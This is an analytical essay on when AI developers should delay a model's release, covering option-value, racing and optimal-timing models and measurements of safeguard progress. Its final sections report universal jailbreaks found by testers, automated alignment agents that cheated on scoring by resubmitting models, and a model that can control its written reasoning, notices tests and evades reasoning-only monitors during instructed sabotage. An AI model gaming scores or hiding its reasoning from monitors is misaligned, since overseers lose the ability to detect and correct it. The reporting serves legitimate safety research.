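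Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with an example in which the initial chance of disaster is 20 per cent, a disaster that is coming takes 20 years on average to arrive, and a sector has a one-in-two chance of getting stuck. The old technology grows at 2 per cent a year. If the new one grows at 2.6 per cent, full adoption should take about 40 years, and if it grows at 3.8 per cent, almost 60.

A better technology can spread more slowly because the damage from a disaster grows with the technology's capabilities, and because faster growth reduces the discounted loss from a short delay. This result holds only when that damage is large, and only after some initial period, because a faster-growing technology also overtakes the old one sooner.

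Private firms in this model adopt the new technology too early because they bear only part of the damage it causes. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use, or creating a "regulatory sandbox" that defers its use in the most dangerous sectors until a set date and leaves the other sectors free to adopt it.

The model gives little support for a short pause in which people only watch. At its rate of learning, 20 years without a disaster would lower the estimated chance of one from 20 per cent to about 8 per cent, but six weeks would lower it only to 19.9 per cent. A six-week delay like Anthropic's would have to produce information much faster, through deliberate work such as testing.

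Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society learns equally fast however many sectors use the technology. They acknowledge that this is a simplification, and that early adoption may in practice help people learn or may increase the risk. One of the main objections to waiting concerns this assumption. If some dangers come to light only when large numbers of people use a model in ways its makers did not foresee, a developer that keeps it in the laboratory will never discover them, and will end up with the 12 in the table above instead of the 20 it could have had.

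If only use can reveal whether the hypothetical model is safe, a small trial may help. Suppose the developer releases the model to a tenth of its users for one period before deciding about the rest. If the harm is proportional to the number of users, the trial yields about 67 on average, nearly as much as waiting for the perfect laboratory test. But if a tenth of the users is enough to cause the full loss of 300, the trial yields only about 13, which is worse than releasing to everyone at once.

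The objection is therefore strong for harms that grow with use, such as bad medical advice, but weak for harms that a single user or escape could cause. A developer worried that its model might help someone build a biological weapon cannot safely find out by releasing the model and watching for attempts. It has to rely on tests under containment, even if they are less realistic.

### When a rival can take the prize

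Waiting is worth less if a rival could take the market in the meantime. Suppose that while the developer in the invented case waits for its perfect test, a rival may capture the whole market and leave it with nothing. If the chance of this is *r*, waiting yields 72 × (1 − *r*), which is better than releasing now unless *r* exceeds about 72 per cent. With the test that misses half the unsafe models, the limit is about 52 per cent. On these numbers, the mere existence of a competitor is a poor reason not to wait, though how close rivals actually are has to be measured.

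The limit drops if the rival's model is dangerous too. Suppose it is as likely to be unsafe as the developer's own, and the developer would suffer the same loss of 300 whoever caused the disaster. Losing the race then brings an average loss of 60, and waiting stops being worthwhile once *r* exceeds about 39 per cent.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, takes this idea much further. He models a race between two players to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do every cognitive task a human can. The player that deploys first is the leader and the other is the follower. Their payoffs are

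leader: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

follower: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

where *V* is the value of the prize, *π* the chance that the system is safe, *D* the cost of a catastrophe to each player, *I* the leader's investment and *S* the follower's share of the prize, which Tan takes to be close to zero.

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − *π*)*D*, appears in both payoffs, so it cancels out when a player compares leading with following. With the 80 per cent chance of safety and the loss of 300 from the invented case, an investment of 10 and a prize of only 50, leading yields −30 and following yields −60. Both players would rather lead, even though leading loses money on average. If the catastrophe is ten times as bad, the payoffs are −570 and −600, but the gap is still 30, so the players still race.

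Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of prizes where this happens. In the example, it runs from 12.5, where leading becomes better than following, to 87.5, where leading becomes profitable in itself. A worse catastrophe raises only the upper end, which widens the region. For the same reason, he expects that a smaller AI disaster would not slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs.

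A developer that believes it is safer than its rival has even more reason to hurry, because it expects going first to lower the chance of catastrophe for everyone. Tan calls this the saviour premium. By the same formula, a developer that thought its rival was safer would have a reason to hold back, though developers probably rarely think this.

His main remedy is a liability that falls only on the leader and so does not cancel out. He calculates that it must equal 2*D*, because each player loses *D* in a catastrophe. In the example, the liability is 600, which raises the prize at which a player will deploy from 12.5 to 162.5, the point at which deployment benefits the two players together. The leader would have to post the money beforehand, since nobody could collect it after an existential disaster.

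In this formula the leader pays only if its system turns out to be unsafe, whereas in the scheme Tan describes it forfeits the money whenever it deploys without an independent safety certificate, whatever happens afterwards. Because that penalty would be certain, a deposit of 120 in the example would deter an uncertified deployment as well as a liability of 600 would. For a global catastrophe, either sum would be unaffordable. Tan accepts that nobody could post 2*D* in full, but argues that any smaller liability would still make waiting more attractive.

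The other remedy is to share the prize. In the example, guaranteeing the follower about 46 per cent of it would have the same effect as the full liability. Reliable monitoring would also help while a rival was clearly far behind, because the leader could then take its time. Near the end of the race it might increase the danger, since a player that saw it was about to lose might deploy an unsafe system in desperation.

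Tan's model does not fully support the conclusion that racing destroys the value of waiting. He assumes that safety improves with research time, but his thresholds compare leading and following at a single moment, so they leave out whatever both players would gain by waiting together. If a joint delay raised the chance of safety from 80 to 90 per cent, it would halve each player's expected loss from catastrophe. Tan does not calculate the value of the option to wait, which he leaves to future research.

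Other models allow for restraint. Tan cites a 2002 model by Helen Weeds in which enough uncertainty leads rival firms to hold back together, though a firm in that model can lose only what it invested. He also cites Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) at RAND, an American research institute, who find that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan replies that they model the choice before a race begins, whereas his players are already racing.

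Anthropic's delay is hard to reconcile with his model, in which no player waits alone. The company may think that coming second would not be ruinous, or that it can wait six weeks and still come first. The model is best read as describing cases where the prize goes to one winner and the rival is ready to deploy at once.

### What a delay cannot give back

Tan argues that regulators should err on the side of delay, because the gains that people lose by waiting are "recoverable and finite". Those gains are finite, but not all of them are recoverable, because some patients will die before a treatment arrives. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's model of when to develop advanced AI, such deaths count heavily against delay. If releasing a model and waiting both do permanent damage, it is not obvious why option value should favour waiting.

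In the theory, a decision is irreversible when the decision-maker can no longer change course. A developer that waits can still release the model next week if the tests go well, while one that has released a catastrophic model has no comparable choice. In the invented case, the fall from 100 to 90 is already a permanent loss, and waiting is still much better than releasing. Deaths caused by delay belong in that figure. Enough of them can make waiting wrong, but their irreversibility does not cancel the value of learning.

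Sometimes, though, waiting also removes options. A model that could help contain an epidemic may be of little use once the disease has spread everywhere. Releasing the model and waiting are then both irreversible, so the developer has to compare what it would lose through each, rather than choose one because it is called cautious.

The theory has limits even when only one decision is irreversible. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the case for holding back applies more widely than economists had generally recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to accept less now for more later. So a society with urgent needs that AI could meet might reasonably refuse a delay that a comfortable society would accept.

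### The same argument applied to regulation

Opponents of AI regulation have also used option value. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, argues in *The Value of Waiting* (2025) that regulators hold an option too, because they can pass a law now or keep their authority in reserve until they know more about where the problems lie. He thinks early rules for a new technology are likely to be wrong, so the flexibility regulators lose by acting must count as a drawback of acting.

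The argument is sound within limits, and the same three conditions apply to it. Legislatures can amend or repeal a bad law, though often slowly and against the wishes of firms that have adapted to it. If AI does irreversible harm while legislatures wait, they will learn about the danger too late to prevent it. A developer's delay keeps its model out of use, whereas a regulator's delay allows developers to release theirs in the meantime.

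Rinehart replies that regulators already have tools they can use while they wait, including more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI, along with consumer protection and product recall powers. These tools are a good reason to be patient about harms that a regulator can stop once they appear. For existential risks, he says that detection matters more than prevention, but this is right only if detection comes early enough for somebody to act. Where it might come too late, a temporary rule requiring testing before release would preserve much of the flexibility he wants.

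## Models of how long to wait and what waiting costs

A developer with good reason to wait still has to decide when to stop waiting. Economists would apply a marginal rule, under which the developer waits as long as another year would reduce expected harm by more than the loss from that year's delay. Better safeguards may have a lot of risk to remove early in a delay, but little remains later, while each further year of delay causes about the same loss as before.

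### Deriving the rule

Suppose that a successful release is worth 1 and a catastrophe is worth 0. The chance of catastrophe starts at *p*₀ and falls at a steady rate *λ*, so that after *t* years it is *p* = *p*₀e^(−*λt*). Each year of delay costs a share *c* of the model's value, for instance because some of the people it would have helped have died. On average, releasing after *t* years is worth

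*W* = e^(−*ct*) × (1 − *p*)

A little more waiting adds value in proportion to *λp*, the speed at which the risk is falling. It loses value in proportion to *c*(1 − *p*), because delay costs nothing in the cases where the release would have ended in catastrophe anyway. The gain and the loss are equal when

*p* = *c* / (*λ* + *c*)

The developer should wait while the risk is above this level, then release the model. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and halves every year, *λ* is about 0.69. With *c* at 2 per cent, the risk falls to the stopping point of 2.8 per cent after about 2.8 years.

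The table keeps the same starting risk and cost of delay but varies the speed of progress.

| Yearly fall in risk | Best wait | Risk at release | Value of release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 20% | 0.80 |
| 10% | 2.1 years | 16% | 0.81 |
| 20% | 4.0 years | 8.2% | 0.85 |
| 50% | 2.8 years | 2.8% | 0.92 |
| 90% | 1.4 years | 0.9% | 0.96 |

The optimal wait is longest when safeguards improve at a moderate rate. If they improve very fast, they are soon ready, and if they improve by less than about 8 per cent a year, delay loses more than it gains from the start. If they do not improve at all (*λ* = 0), the developer may as well decide at once whether to release the model now or never.

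Waiting too long is a smaller mistake here than releasing too soon. If the risk halves every year, releasing after one year is about as good as releasing after six (both 0.88), even though the first is less than two years before the best time and the second is more than three years after it. The developer could wait 11 years before doing worse than if it had released immediately.

The rule can fail when progress is uneven. A developer that looks only one year ahead would stop waiting in a year when its researchers achieved little, even if a breakthrough was likely the year after. It has to compare whole waiting plans as well as the next year.

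### When giving up beats waiting

On these assumptions giving up can never win, because a catastrophe and a model that nobody releases both count as 0, so even a terrible gamble is worth more than nothing. In reality a catastrophe would leave people much worse off than if the model had never existed. Let never releasing be worth 0 and a catastrophe be a loss *L* times as large as the gain from success. Releasing now is then worth (1 − *p*) − *pL*, which is better than giving up only if

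*p* < 1 / (1 + *L*)

If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as success is good, the developer should not release the model while the risk is above 10 per cent. But a risk above 10 per cent is not enough reason to give the model up for good, because waiting may lower it. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and halves every year, the best plan is to wait a little over six years, until it is about 0.3 per cent.

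Giving up the model for good is better than delaying it only if the risk would stay above the threshold however long the developer waited. This could happen if safeguards could not reduce the risk below 12 per cent, or if they improved too slowly. The model's benefit shrinks with each year of delay but the harm from a catastrophe does not, so the threshold falls over time. In this example, a risk that fell by less than 2 per cent a year would never get below it.

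### Very long delays for the sake of future people

How long it is best to wait depends heavily on whose losses *c* includes. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) counts everyone who could live if civilisation spread through the local supercluster of galaxies. On its most conservative estimate, each second of delay in that spread loses more than ten trillion potential lives.

Bostrom concluded that safety matters more than speed, even though this looks like an overwhelming argument for speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny fraction of what is possible, whereas extinction loses all of it. He calculated that cutting existential risk (the risk of extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential) by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years, which is 1 percent of a billion.

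In the marginal rule, Bostrom's figures make *c* about one in a billion a year, but this does not imply that anyone should wait for millions of years. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and halves every year, the best wait is about 27 years, because by then almost no risk remains. If the risk instead falls by 1 per cent a year, the best wait is about 1,400 years.

Other dangers shorten both waits. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that something else, such as a pandemic or a nuclear war, destroys civilisation first, and that the new technology would have prevented it. The 27-year wait then shrinks to seven years, and the 1,400-year wait to about 80.

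The result also depends on counting a life that never begins as a loss, a view many people reject. Bostrom acknowledged in 2003 that someone who cares only about people who exist, or who will exist anyway, would have to give speed more weight, because those people must live long enough to benefit.

### Bostrom's case for a short delay

More than twenty years later, Bostrom (2026) worked out what that narrower view implies in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which considers only the interests of people now alive. Superintelligence here means AI far beyond human ability, though he declines to define it precisely. He likens launching it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette, because everyone now alive will die without it.

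His first model allows only two choices, launching now or never. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, medicine keeps everybody's chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

so *x* can be as high as 97 per cent. This is the threshold for giving up again. Success gains 1,360 years and catastrophe loses 40, so *L* is only about 0.03. If superintelligence added just 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be 33 per cent.

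Even where launching beats never launching, waiting may be better than either. Bostrom's second model therefore adds safety work that reduces the risk at a rate *r*. With *m*₀ as the yearly death rate before the launch (1 in 40) and *m*₁ as the rate after a successful one (1 in 1,400), the best moment to launch is when

*p* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

This is almost the marginal rule, with the death rate as the cost of delay. The small difference arises because people go on living their ordinary lives while they wait. The formula gives these delays:

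| Risk at the start | Risk falls 1% a year | 5% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 8.8 years | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 18 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

Bostrom concludes that the best delay is usually short, and that long ones make sense only when the starting risk is very high and safety work progresses slowly but not too slowly. In his model, if the risk starts above 97 per cent and cannot fall, people should never launch. But the risk can still be very high after a short delay. When it falls by 1 per cent a year, for example, people should launch as soon as it is below 69 per cent.

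Bostrom then varies the assumptions. Valuing future years less than present ones usually lengthens the wait, because it reduces the value of distant benefits. With a risk that starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, a discount rate of 3 per cent lengthens the wait from 9.4 years to 11.3. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, the wait falls to 6.7 years, and if it is ten times as good, to 4.1. However good that life is, the wait never falls below 3.6 years, because people still want to survive to enjoy it. He also allows for people who dislike gambling with the years they already have, which lengthens the delays, but not drastically.

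### Waiting after the system exists

Bostrom gets his most useful result for developers by dropping the unrealistic assumption that progress is steady. He divides the time before launch into two phases. In the first, nobody can build artificial general intelligence (AGI), and safety researchers must work on weaker systems. In the second, AGI exists, but its makers hold it back from full deployment.

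Bostrom expects safety work to speed up at the start of the second phase, because researchers can then examine the real system and use it to help them. He expects progress to be very rapid for some weeks or months, then fast for about another year. It then slows for several years to roughly its pace in the first phase, and finally becomes very slow. With this pattern, the best pause after the system exists often lasts months or a few years. In many cases, it is also best to hurry through the first phase to reach the productive period sooner. He calls this policy "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

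In the simple model, suppose the risk is 20 per cent when the system is finished, then falls at a rate of 90 per cent a year for three months, 50 per cent a year for the next twelve, and 10 per cent a year after that. With *c* at 2 per cent, the developer should end the pause after 15 months, because progress then slows. The risk by that point is 5.6 per cent. Waiting 15 months before the system existed, with the risk falling at 10 per cent a year, would have reduced it only to 17.5 per cent.

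If Bostrom is right about this pattern, a delay before training, like the one Anthropic announced in November 2026, improves safety less per week than a delay after training. But he assumes that a finished system is safe to study. Waiting before training may still be better for a developer worried that the weights could be stolen or that the model could escape during testing.

The pause may also produce evidence about how dangerous the system is. In another model, Bostrom supposes that people don't know the starting risk, which is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1 to 99 per cent. They test the system each time safety work has removed another fifth of the risk, and it fails with a probability equal to its current risk. By the first test, the average risk is 40 per cent. A pass lowers this average to 24 per cent, and a failure raises it to 64 per cent.

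Under these conditions, the best plan is to launch early if the tests go well and keep waiting if they go badly, rather than fix a launch date in advance. In his model, testing raises expected value, sometimes by shortening the delay and sometimes by lowering the risk at launch. As with option value generally, testing helps only if the people in charge are prepared to act on the results.

### What a delay costs people now alive

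Bostrom counts the 170,000 people who die each day of disease, ageing and other causes as the toll of forgoing superintelligence. At that rate, about 7 million people would die during a six-week delay. Even if superintelligence would have saved all of them, the lives lost to the delay would be less than 0.1 per cent of the world's population. The delay would therefore be worth it for people now alive if it reduced the chance of extinction by about 1 in 1,100.

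His formula probably overestimates how many people would die during a short delay. It gives everybody the same 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year, which would mean 200 million deaths a year in a population of 8 billion. His own figure for daily deaths implies 62 million a year, or 0.8 per cent. The rate is lower because most people with decades left are unlikely to die in the next two or three years. Using 0.8 per cent in the formula raises the best wait for a 20 per cent risk that halves every year from 2.6 years to about 4.3.

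Using an average also leaves out a conflict between people's interests. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, Bostrom's formula implies that somebody with ten years to live should want a delay of about four months, while somebody with sixty years left should want almost thirteen years. People who are ill or poor also have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch. Giving extra weight to the worst off, as many theories of justice do, would therefore tend to shorten the delay.

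The delay would be much longer if death rates fell for some reason other than superintelligence. Bostrom gives the example of a treatment expected to cut age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years. Waiting 50 years for a safer system would then do less harm than waiting ten years does now. In his main tables, Bostrom assumes that no such treatment arrives, which makes superintelligence look like the only route to longer life. But he also thinks that systems just short of AGI may make the world more dangerous, for example by spreading the ability to make biological weapons, which would be a reason to keep the pause short.

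### Objections to the 2026 model

Bostrom's footnote 21 allows readers to interpret the probability of doom as the expected share of the population that dies. A critic pointed out that, on this reading, the go/no-go model favours killing 97 per cent of people for certain so that the remaining 3 per cent can live for 1,400 years. The average is 42 years each, more than the 40 they would otherwise have. Most people would find this monstrous. The gamble that Bostrom actually considers may be even worse, because extinction leaves no survivors to have descendants.

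Bostrom answered that he doesn't call a 97 per cent risk acceptable. The figure is only the break-even point for life expectancy under stated assumptions, and his later models include considerations that the first leaves out. He also saw reasons to treat a programme of killing differently from allowing technology to progress, even if the expected numbers match, and noted that the killing would produce extremely unequal outcomes.

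This is a fair defence against the charge of endorsing mass murder, but it doesn't address the point about descendants, because his later models also treat extinction as only the sum of individual deaths.

A small sacrifice for future people would allow a much longer delay. If the risk of extinction at launch starts at 50 per cent and falls by 5 per cent a year, the best delay for people now alive is 8.8 years, which leaves them with a 32 per cent risk and a life expectancy of about 774 years. Giving up a tenth of that life expectancy would let them wait almost 22 years and halve the risk to 16 per cent. Anyone who cares even moderately about what happens after their own death should probably prefer the longer wait.

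Häggström attacks Bostrom's analysis more broadly in *Full speed ahead!*. He is a Swedish mathematician who credits Bostrom with much of his own thinking about AI, but he finds it reckless to publish the analysis for existing people first and leave the rest for a future that may never come. He accuses Bostrom of setting up a motte-and-bailey, in which someone advances a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. Here the bold claim would be that the world should hurry, and the modest one that hurrying follows from a particular set of assumptions.

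Bostrom does state the assumption in his subtitle, *Mundane Considerations for Existing People*, and writes that the analysis implies no particular policy on its own. In reply to similar criticism, he said that he did not think the person-affecting view was correct all things considered, but that it might be part of a more plausible view. He added that voters and governments already give little weight to people who may live thousands of years from now. That is true, but governments do not ignore the next few generations, who would lose everything if humanity went extinct.

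Häggström also argues that the model leaves out what existing people want. He doubts that many ordinary people would accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000. He thinks anyone proposing to take such a risk should first have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and he criticises Bostrom for not discussing consent.

The argument from consent supports delay more clearly than it supports giving up the model for good. While a developer waits, it can still ask people for their consent, and a majority that refuses today can agree later. Nobody can withdraw consent after a catastrophic release. But the argument also counts against delay, because waiting harms people who will die before the benefits arrive, without their consent.

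The critic who raised footnote 21 also wondered whether the wait would ever end, since people who calculated a three-year delay now might calculate another three years when they used the model again next year. This does not happen in the basic model. A risk of 20 per cent that halves every year calls for a delay of 2.6 years, and after one year, with the risk at 10 per cent, the remaining delay is 1.6 years. The people in charge could still postpone endlessly, and Bostrom compares them to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water.

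### Growth against the risk of extinction

Bostrom's high thresholds depend on the prospect of much longer lives. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) shows how much lower they are when AI mainly makes people richer. In Jones's simpler model, AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year but carries a yearly risk of extinction, and people decide how long to run it. They should stop when the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, reaches the growth rate divided by the yearly risk.

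Jones estimates that Americans now value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times average annual consumption. If growth is 10 per cent a year and the yearly risk is 1 per cent, the ratio of growth to risk is 10, so it is worth running the AI until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their consumption. If the risk is 2 per cent, the ratio is 5, which is already below six, so they should switch the AI off immediately.

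How long they run it in the first case depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people grow richer, which economists measure with a coefficient, *γ*. When *γ* is 1, people should run the AI for 40 years, which makes them 55 times richer but carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. When *γ* is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, with a total extinction risk of about 4 per cent.

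Jones's second model more closely resembles the decision to release a system. Society faces the extinction risk once, when it adopts AI, and he calculates the highest risk worth taking. He assumes that without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year.

| *γ* | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10% and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
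| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

For people whose appetite for consumption is limited, even infinite wealth is not worth a large chance of death. Longer life can be worth such a risk, because it is the same kind of good that extinction takes away. The two economic arguments therefore agree more than their different risk limits suggest. Under the rule for giving up, a limit of 4.9 per cent means that a catastrophe is about 19 times as bad as success is good, while Bostrom's limit of 97 per cent means that it is a thirtieth as bad as success is good.

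This kind of cutoff determines whether to adopt a technology at its present risk, but not whether it would be better to wait. Jones notes that delaying until the risk falls may be best, but he does not model delay. With a limit of 4.9 per cent, a system whose risk started at 20 per cent and halved every year would become acceptable after about two years, though the marginal rule might justify a longer wait. If the risk stayed at 10 per cent, people should give the system up unless it would also halve the death rate.

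Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* by adding pauses to its model. In August 2025, a correction to Houlden's work reported that the original code had found local rather than global optima, and that pauses were the best choice in some cases after all. A developer that looks only one step ahead makes the same mistake. The error is also a reason not to rely on the exact lengths of delay that such models produce.

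Jones, like Bostrom, treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. He acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse, and that their view could justify stricter limits.

### How a badly made pause can do harm

In all these models, people can simply choose a delay and later end it. Bostrom lists many ways a real pause could go wrong. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause when it matters. Badly written rules may create paperwork that slows useful products without making anyone safer. Development may move to less careful companies or countries, or into military programmes exempt from the pause.

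Some of the harms could appear after the pause ends. If chips and algorithms continue to improve while developers train no new models, the next model may be a much larger jump than any before it, and society will have had no experience with the steps in between. Enforcing a long pause might require a powerful surveillance system, which could remain in place after it was no longer needed. Bostrom fears that a moratorium could become a permanent ban, either formally or through repeated extensions.

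He offers no probabilities for these harms, so the list cannot show that a pause would do more harm than good. Most of them apply to government bans, and he finds a delay by a single leading developer relatively attractive. Such a delay needs no new enforcement system and tends to end when a rival catches up. Early in 2026, he judged that no developer led by more than a few months. A six-week delay would fit within such a lead, but the delays of several years in his tables would not.

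### From superintelligence to one commercial model

The general form of these results applies to an ordinary frontier model. A developer should wait while the risk is falling fast, stop waiting when progress slows, and adjust the release date in response to test results. It should give the model up only if the risk seems likely to stay too high to justify release.

Bostrom's numbers do not apply to a single commercial model, which will not raise life expectancy to 1,400 years. If it raised everyone's life expectancy by one month, which would be extraordinary for one product, his formula would justify an extinction risk of at most 0.2 per cent, compared with 97 per cent for superintelligence. Delaying the model also would not cause 170,000 deaths a day, because most of those people would die with or without it.

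In Bostrom's model, never launching means that humanity never gets superintelligence, whereas a company that abandons one frontier AI model loses only what that model would have added before a successor arrived. Giving up or delaying a single model therefore sacrifices much less than giving up superintelligence or delaying it for the same length of time.

For the hypothetical model that earns £50 million a week, the best wait depends heavily on whether output is lost or deferred. Six weeks of work on safeguards cut its chance of killing 100,000 people from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000. If safeguards continue to improve at the same proportional rate, the expected harm falls by about £61 million a week at first, then more slowly. If each week's output is lost for good, the best wait under the marginal rule is about five days. If the output is only deferred, a week of delay costs £1.75 million in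 interest, and the best wait is about 13 weeks. A disproportion factor of 10 would lengthen the five-day wait to about nine weeks.

The condition for giving this model up is simpler because it does not depend on how the developer classifies its output. An accident would cause £226 billion of harm, about 87 times what the model would earn. Without a disproportion factor, abandonment is better than release only if the risk would stay above about 1.1 per cent, more than ten times its starting level. With a factor of 10, the threshold is about 0.11 per cent, barely above the starting risk. If the accident would kill everyone, the threshold is about 1 in 7 million even without the factor, and waiting could replace abandonment only if someone could show that the safeguards had reduced the risk to that level.

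## Measurements of whether safeguards improve during a delay

All these calculations depend on how fast the risk falls while the developer waits, and nobody has measured that rate directly. Measuring it would require comparing a delayed model with the same model released on time. Researchers have instead compared successive models, or tested one model before and after extra training. Their results show how quickly safeguards can improve when people work on them, but not how much improvement a delay would add, because companies also improve safeguards between ordinary releases.

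A developer that delays a finished model could fairly easily measure whether its safeguards improve during the delay. It would keep a copy of the model and its safeguards as they stood on the original release date. When the delay ended, the same testers would attack the saved and current versions without knowing which was which.

### Resistance to misuse

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measures how long an expert needs to defeat a model's safeguards. Its testers look for a universal jailbreak, an attack that reliably gets the model to answer many different requests it should refuse. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models released six months apart. On requests for help with biological misuse, the expert needed 10 minutes to defeat the earlier model's safeguards and more than seven hours to defeat the later one's,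 about 40 times as long.

At a steady rate, that improvement would multiply the required effort by about 2.3 in six weeks, from seven hours to 16. But it probably came in steps, because AISI attributes it to companies adding layers of defence, such as monitors that screen conversations as they happen. A delay that ended a week before a new layer was ready would miss most of the gain.

Making an attack 40 times harder doesn't cut the risk to a fortieth. An attacker who gives up after an hour will defeat only the earlier model, but one willing to spend a week will defeat both. AISI expects a novice to need far longer than its experts, so the better safeguards probably do more to stop amateurs than skilled groups. The comparison covers only two models, and the expert defeated the earlier one through a weakness that was already public.

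AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. It also found that more capable models were not much harder to attack, and that differences in capability explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in robustness. The effort a company had put into its defences mattered most. A developer therefore can't expect safeguards to mature simply because time passes or its models become more capable.

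Progress has also been uneven across types of harm. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) put the time needed for a jailbreak at five hours for biological misuse, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content.

FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI security, found even larger differences between companies. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it ran 1,500 attacks against each of four leading models. Finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same search found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which put the cost for those two above $14,200. FAR.AI used only publicly documented techniques, so new ones might still work against those two models.

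All four models were on the market at the same time, so the gap reflects what their makers did rather than how long they waited. This is good evidence that a short delay could help a developer with weak safeguards, because the engineering it needs already exists. Progress is harder to predict for a developer with the best safeguards, because it has nobody to copy.

### Automated work on alignment

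Safeguards against misuse do little to stop a model from behaving badly on its own. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could reduce ten known failures, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth). Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes and received a score from tests whose questions it could not see. It repeated this process for up to 48 hours.

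A method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the original model's result and a perfect one. The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a test the agents had not optimised for, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In two comparison runs on sycophancy, however, the agents closed only 23 and 29 per cent of the gap.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. The researchers' ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favoured the agents because they could learn from their earlier scores, while the researchers could not revise their ideas. For a developer planning a delay, the cost matters more than this comparison. Each agent used about $4 of computing an hour, not counting the chips that trained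 the models, so five agents could work throughout a six-week delay for about $20,000.

The experiment covers only failures that researchers already know how to measure. Chen and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, did not test whether the gains would last through extensive further training on other tasks. They also warn that harder failures may appear only when a model works for days at a time. Experiments on those failures would take much longer, and alignment might improve more slowly than capability.

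*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2026) describes a worse outcome. Automated research could look convincing but contain errors that neither people nor agents notice, even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work. A developer relying on it would wrongly conclude it had met its end condition, and would resume. The agents in the experiment by Chen and colleagues worked on problems where errors are relatively easy to catch. Even there, 39 of their 1,601 methods involved cheating, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance.

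### Better behaviour and weaker oversight

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as better aligned and harder to jailbreak than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but also harder to monitor. In much of this monitoring, another AI model checks the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts) for signs of misbehaviour. The figures below come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

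| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions hijack the model within 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% | Better |
| Model tries to get round a warning or barrier | 64% | 19% | Better |
| Misaligned outcomes in simulated office work | 8.0% | 3.0% | Better |
| Serious flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 | Better |
| Model controls its written reasoning when told to | 16.1% | 60.9% | Worse |
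| Reasoning in coding tasks shows awareness of a test | 2.8% | 9.6% | Worse |

OpenAI tested the models' control over their reasoning by telling them, for example, to alternate capital and small letters throughout it, or to think about something unrelated to the question. The figures are for passages of similar length, and GPT-5.5 Thinking, an earlier model, scored only 1.7 per cent. A model that can follow such instructions may be able to keep incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning. Astra can also do much more without writing any reasoning, which leaves a monitor with only its actions to judge.

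The loss of oversight is only partial. When OpenAI instructed Astra to carry out hidden sabotage, the model sometimes evaded monitors with access only to its reasoning, but it almost never evaded a sensitive monitor that also had access to its actions. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could disguise the reasoning a task requires as ordinary, unrelated text.

The trend is more worrying than the current level. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, predicts that monitoring of this kind will very probably no longer work within a year. This is a forecast, not a measurement, but OpenAI also expects that similar declines in future models would soon leave it much less confident of detecting many kinds of misbehaviour.

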